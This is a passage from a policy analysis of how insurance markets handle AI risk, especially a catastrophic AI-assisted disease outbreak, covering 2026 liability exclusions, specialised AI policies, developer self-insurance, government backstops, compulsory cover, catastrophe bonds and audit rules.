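The first is size. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about 812 Canadian dollars, and one company could pay even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1.41 trillion at the official value of life. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

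Insurers can't learn how often outbreaks occur by waiting for more data. If 10,000 retailers make about 100 chatbot claims in a year, an insurer can already estimate the rate to within about 20%. At the forecasters' median of 0.3% a year, observing 100 outbreaks would take about 33,000 years, and the technology would change long before the second outbreak.

Keeping losses independent is even harder. An insurer worried about a flaw in one AI model can limit how many of its customers depend on that model. It can't diversify this way against an epidemic, which would infect the customers of every AI company and people who have never used AI.

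Customers know more about their own risks than insurers do, which causes two problems. One is moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the harm. The other is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover, which suggests that insurers are right to worry about adverse selection. Inspection can reduce both problems for a chatbot, but it helps less with biological misuse because the developer doesn't know the odds either.

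### The exclusions of 2026

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs such as defamation. Many insurers use standard policy wording drafted by the company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes claims for injury, property damage and defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only claims for defamation and similar wrongs, so a policy with that exclusion could still pay for a death. A third form applies to policies that cover finished products.

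State insurance commissioners review such changes. According to CSIS, the technology publication *The Information* reported in April 2026 that commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

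The second number overstates the retreat. CSIS counts a little over 60 insurance groups that filed exclusions, so each group averages about 40 filings. A company that files one form in 40 states probably appears 40 times in the total. Insurers may also file an exclusion without using it. AIG, one of the largest insurers, adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to apply this one. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that can also apply to AI claims.

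W.R. Berkley, another insurer, drafted a very broad exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. To win in court after an outbreak, victims would have to prove that a model's help was decisive, but merely alleging that the model was used could free the developer's insurer from paying.

Most policies still neither name AI losses nor exclude them, which is known as silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS attributes a similar figure, limited to AI agents, to a July 2026 report that Aon helped write, so the two figures are probably the same estimate.

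Silent cover may not pay out when a policyholder makes a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. Silent cover also does nothing to encourage safety, because an insurer that hasn't asked about AI charges a law firm that checks its chatbot's citations the same premium as one that doesn't.

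In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. It said it would advise clients to leave insurers that did so. Marsh represents the buyers of insurance, who prefer broad policies, and a clear exclusion at least tells a business that it needs other cover. Lloyd's of London took that view of cyberattacks, and from 2020 it required its members to state in each policy whether cyberattacks were covered. CSIS recommends the same for AI, which seems better than leaving judges to decide what a policy covers.

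### Specialised policies and their limits

There is a small market for business insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million and requires its customers to pass an audit, with outside tests every quarter. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC covers AI-generated content that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation.

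These products address commercial harms. According to Bloomberg Law, some pay only if the customer was using a model named in the policy for its declared purpose, a condition that helping an attacker would not meet. A table that the Geneva Association adapted from Aon has the same emphasis. It compares 14 AI dangers with eight common types of policy. The dangers include defamation, discrimination, patent infringement, product recalls and even autonomous weapons, but there is no entry for a model that helps a person make a weapon. Such a claim might come under bodily injury.

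CSIS counts 90 of the table's 112 combinations as excluded, or about 80%, but this overstates the gap in cover. The original label is "excluded, unless customised contingent liability added", so a customer might be able to buy some of this cover separately. Nobody would expect cover for many of the other combinations, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The underlying broker's analysis dates from 2023, so it doesn't reflect the present wave of exclusions.

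Leading developers need far more than $50 million. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. If 100,000 people died, that would provide their families with $3,000 per death. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

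Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered insuring themselves, either with investors' money or through a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can be a convenient way to set money aside, but unless it passes some of the risk to an outside reinsurer, no independent party has a reason to check the developer's safeguards.

When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It added that its existing policies might not be enough for liability from misuse by third parties, and that it might be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all" (National Law Review). The filing also lists the design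 of biological weapons as one way people could misuse AI (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026).

Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The passage is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic has had to buy cover there and its account matches those of brokers and insurers. The filing also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), so Anthropic's cover fell short even for a commercial loss it could afford.

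Developers pass some of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a clinic that pays $20,000 a year faces a $2 million claim because the model gave dangerous advice, it can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. Leading developers do promise to cover customers' copyright claims, and Sellers notes that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped promises of this kind. Such contracts don't bind outbreak victims who never signed one, but they mean that a business using AI may be easier to sue than the developer and less able to pay.

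### A claim after an outbreak

An outbreak caused with AI help would lead to claims under many kinds of insurance. The table gives the likely result for an American policy with common terms. Contracts vary, and courts have not decided a case like this.

| Policy | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Developer's general liability | Often no payment, because of a communicable-disease exclusion; an AI exclusion might apply too |
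| Developer's professional liability | Pays mainly for customers' financial losses and usually excludes bodily injury |
| Specialised AI policy | Pays for named errors, up to $25–50 million |
| A closed restaurant's property policy | Usually no payment, because of a virus exclusion and a requirement of physical damage |
| Workers' compensation | Pays if the employee can show that the infection came from work |
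| Life and health insurance | Generally pays, whatever caused the outbreak |

Insurers added the virus exclusion to many commercial property policies in 2006, after the SARS epidemic. It protected them during COVID-19, when thousands of American businesses claimed for lost income and most courts sided with the insurers. The standard communicable-disease exclusion for general liability is more than ten years old, and insurers and reinsurers used such exclusions more widely after 2020. The standard exclusion applies to injuries from the transmission of a disease, even if the victim accuses the policyholder of carelessly failing to prevent it. Lawyers could argue about whether it applies to a developer whose model helped the attacker, but the wording is broad enough to give the insurer a good case.

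If the outbreak was an attack, terrorism exclusions might apply as well. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but only on the same terms as their other cover. A policy that excludes biological agents whatever the cause can therefore exclude a biological attack, and the government doesn't share losses that no policy pays. The Treasury can certify an attack as terrorism only if the attacker was trying to coerce the public or the government, so an attack carried out from private rage might not qualify.

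Verisk's new forms therefore change little for an outbreak, because a developer whose policy already excludes communicable disease loses almost no further cover when its insurer adds CG 40 47. The forms affect commercial customers much more, since a shop or clinic may have been relying on silent cover for its chatbot.

Insurers that cover lives, medical care and workers are the most certain to pay for an outbreak. State laws generally forbid workers' compensation insurers from excluding terrorism, including biological attacks. But these insurers deal with employers and families, and have no contract that would let them ask an AI developer for test results or charge it more for weak safeguards. The insurers that do have such contracts have mostly excluded losses from an outbreak. Hardly any insurer therefore has both a large stake in preventing an outbreak and the means to influence a developer.

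### Can insurers make developers safer?

CSIS believes that insurance could become one of the country's most effective safety regulators if governments helped insurers verify what AI companies do. It points to car insurers, who in 1959 founded the institute whose crash tests still influence vehicle design. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper that recommends them, so CSIS isn't neutral about this remedy.

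Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. In their account, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance further attacks by reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS accepts this history but thinks that better standards, and the incident data that Schwarcz and Wolff also want, could keep it from happening again.

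Trout, who had earlier proposed a nuclear-style scheme for AI, argued in December 2025 that a specialised mutual insurer covering catastrophes could succeed where cyber insurers had failed. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so if one member's carelessness could cost the others money, they have a reason to inspect it. If there is only one mutual, a member can't leave for a more lenient insurer, which answers the criticism about competition. But five developers under the same commercial pressure might still all vote for easy requirements.

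The amount of cover matters at least as much as who owns the insurer. An insurer gains from a safety measure only by paying less in claims, and its policy limit caps those claims. If a measure lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, an insurer with a limit of *L* will spend at most Δ*p* × *L* a year on it. For a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and a $50 million limit, that is $50,000. If the catastrophe were an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the same reduction would be worth $1.4 billion a year to society.

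A laboratory uplift trial costs about $1.9 million. Even if one trial a year cut the annual chance of a full-limit payout by 0.1 percentage points, the policy limit would have to be $1.9 billion for the insurer to break even. Auditing a customer's chatbot is a much better use of the insurer's money. If the insurer expects to pay $4 million a year for the chatbot's errors, a $200,000 audit that cuts that amount by a quarter saves it $1 million. The insurer can also tell within a year or two whether the audit worked, and it can use the same method on the next customer.

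Insurers learn from lawsuits which harms are expensive and from claims data how often they occur, and then test for those harms. This could work well for false medical advice or defamation. But it leads insurers to give a biological danger no weight until someone has sued over it, and little even then if the policy limit is low.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears that AI will be uninsurable will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about commercial harm, since several insurers began offering explicit cover for it without government help. But cyber insurers learned to price their policies from a series of expensive breaches, including those at Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017,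 and insurers can't wait for a comparable series of epidemics to learn how to price cover for biological attacks.

### A government backstop

If private insurers can't bear the largest losses, a government could promise to cover the rest. CSIS proposes a layered backstop similar to the nuclear scheme. In its sketch, private insurers would cover about $500 million, a pool financed by the industry would add some tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. CSIS cites the July 2026 report, whose 37 contributors came from insurers, AIUC, Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. Its contributors warn against copying the terrorism backstop, which they say works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard.

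Making the industry pay before the government is a sensible way to keep developers careful about moderately large losses, but it does much less for the largest ones. With a $20 billion industry pool, the first two layers would pay about 1.5% of a $1.41 trillion loss. The government would bear the rest, or victims would if Congress set a cap.

A government's free promise to cover a developer's largest liabilities is valuable even in years when it pays nothing, because lenders, customers and investors will treat the company as safer than it is. The developer also has less reason to spend on precautions. So CSIS isn't quite right to describe its backstop as a contingency that would cost nothing if it never had to pay. A government could charge for the promise, but it would have to set the price using the same unreliable forecasts that deter private insurers.

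The definition of a covered event might unintentionally exclude biological misuse. CSIS suggests covering a defined category of failure in a widely used model. If a model accurately answers an attacker's question, the developer could call this a failure of its safeguards, and the Treasury could reply that the model worked as designed. Such disputes take time to resolve. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

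CSIS proposes preparing the backstop now and activating it only once better loss data exist. This is prudent for chatbot failures, but the data needed to justify activating it for an outbreak might come only from the outbreak itself. It would therefore be better to decide beforehand who pays the hospitals.

### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Like Trout's nuclear-style scheme, this would give a poorly funded developer more reason to take precautions, provided the premium depended on its safeguards.

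For a rich developer, insurance may instead weaken the incentive to take precautions. A company with $300 billion at stake has a strong reason to prevent a $10 billion loss. If it must insure that loss and the insurer can't observe its precautions, its premium stays the same however careful it is. A large deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, would restore some of the incentive.

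Lawmakers would also have to choose how much coverage to require. At $50 million, every large developer could comply easily, but the policy would make almost no difference in a catastrophe. At $100 billion, no insurer would sell the policy, so the requirement would become a ban, as it could under the proposal for published weights.

Developers could also choose the least demanding insurer, since the law would require them to buy a policy but not a strict one. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that many would. A regulator could prevent this by writing a minimum inspection into the law, but most of the benefit would then come from the inspection, which the legislature could require without involving insurers.

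### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and receive interest well above the normal rate. If the named disaster occurs, some or all of their money goes to pay for the damage. An AI developer could be required to issue such bonds for outbreaks. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, because it would already be in a separate account.

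The price would probably be high. If investors wanted five percentage points above the normal rate on a $1 billion bond, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year to cover an expected loss of $3 million, assuming the forecasters' median of 0.3% is right. Investors who can't tell whether the chance is 0.005% or 1% have good reason to ask for a wide margin. The supply of money is also limited, since the whole catastrophe bond market was worth roughly $60 billion at the end of 2025, about 4% of the loss from an outbreak with 100,000 deaths.

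Deciding when the bond pays is harder. If investors lose their money only when someone proves that the developer's model helped the attacker, victims may wait for years while experts argue. If the bond pays after any epidemic above a certain death toll, there is little to dispute, but natural epidemics would account for much of the risk. Better safeguards on the model would then hardly lower the interest rate, so the developer would get almost no reward for installing them.

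Simple triggers can also work badly. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries in a pandemic. The conditions for payment were so demanding that money for COVID-19 arrived only in the spring of 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

A bond that pays the developer's legal debts creates moral hazard, because it protects the developer from the consequences of carelessness. The bond could instead pay hospitals and victims directly, without reducing what the developer owes them, which would leave the developer's incentives intact. The contract could also raise the interest rate whenever the developer failed a safety audit. A two-percentage-point increase on a $1 billion bond would cost the developer $20 million a year, even before any harm occurred.

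### What safety rules could supply

Lenders and insurers can base interest rates and premiums on an audit only if somebody carries out a good one. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires leading developers to obtain outside audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS criticises this law and New York's because neither licenses auditors or sets standards for their independence, so developers can pick a lenient one. From July 2027, Connecticut may license up to five organisations to verify AI systems, and a company whose system passes can use the result as evidence in court. Participation is voluntary, and companies with weak safeguards are the least likely to volunteer.

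Licensed auditors could also help insurers assess the most dangerous models. Developers may restrict these models to vetted users as a precaution, but then insurers can't examine them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted release leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A law could give a few security-cleared auditors access to the unrestricted model and let them report a grade to insurers, without revealing the test questions or the model's answers.

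Incident data would need similar care. CSIS proposes that NIST run an anonymous database, like the one American pilots have used to report near-misses since 1976, and that reporting be compulsory for severe incidents. It argues that AI incident reports, unlike reports of software flaws, seldom help attackers, because nobody can exploit a report that a model invented a medical billing code. That is true of most commercial harms, but a detailed account of how someone got dangerous help with biology could guide the next person. Officials would have to keep such reports secret and give insurers only counts and broad categories.

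Developers also need some assurance that honest reports won't be used against them. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some cases cite a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its executives liability cover. He presented this as a way to strengthen the voluntary agreement that developers signed in September. But it might weaken the agreement, because executives who could lose their cover over a written warning have a reason to discourage people from writing one. The pilots' database works partly because pilots who file reports get limited protection from punishment.

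Even with good audits and data, insurers could not work out the odds of an outbreak, but they could still help enforce a rule meant to prevent one. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply because most ports won't admit an uninsured ship. A legislature could likewise forbid insurers from selling commercial AI cover to a developer that had failed a biological safety audit. The developer would then risk losing customers who insist on insured suppliers, even though no policy covered an outbreak. The ban would put no such pressure on a group that gives its model away and has no customers.
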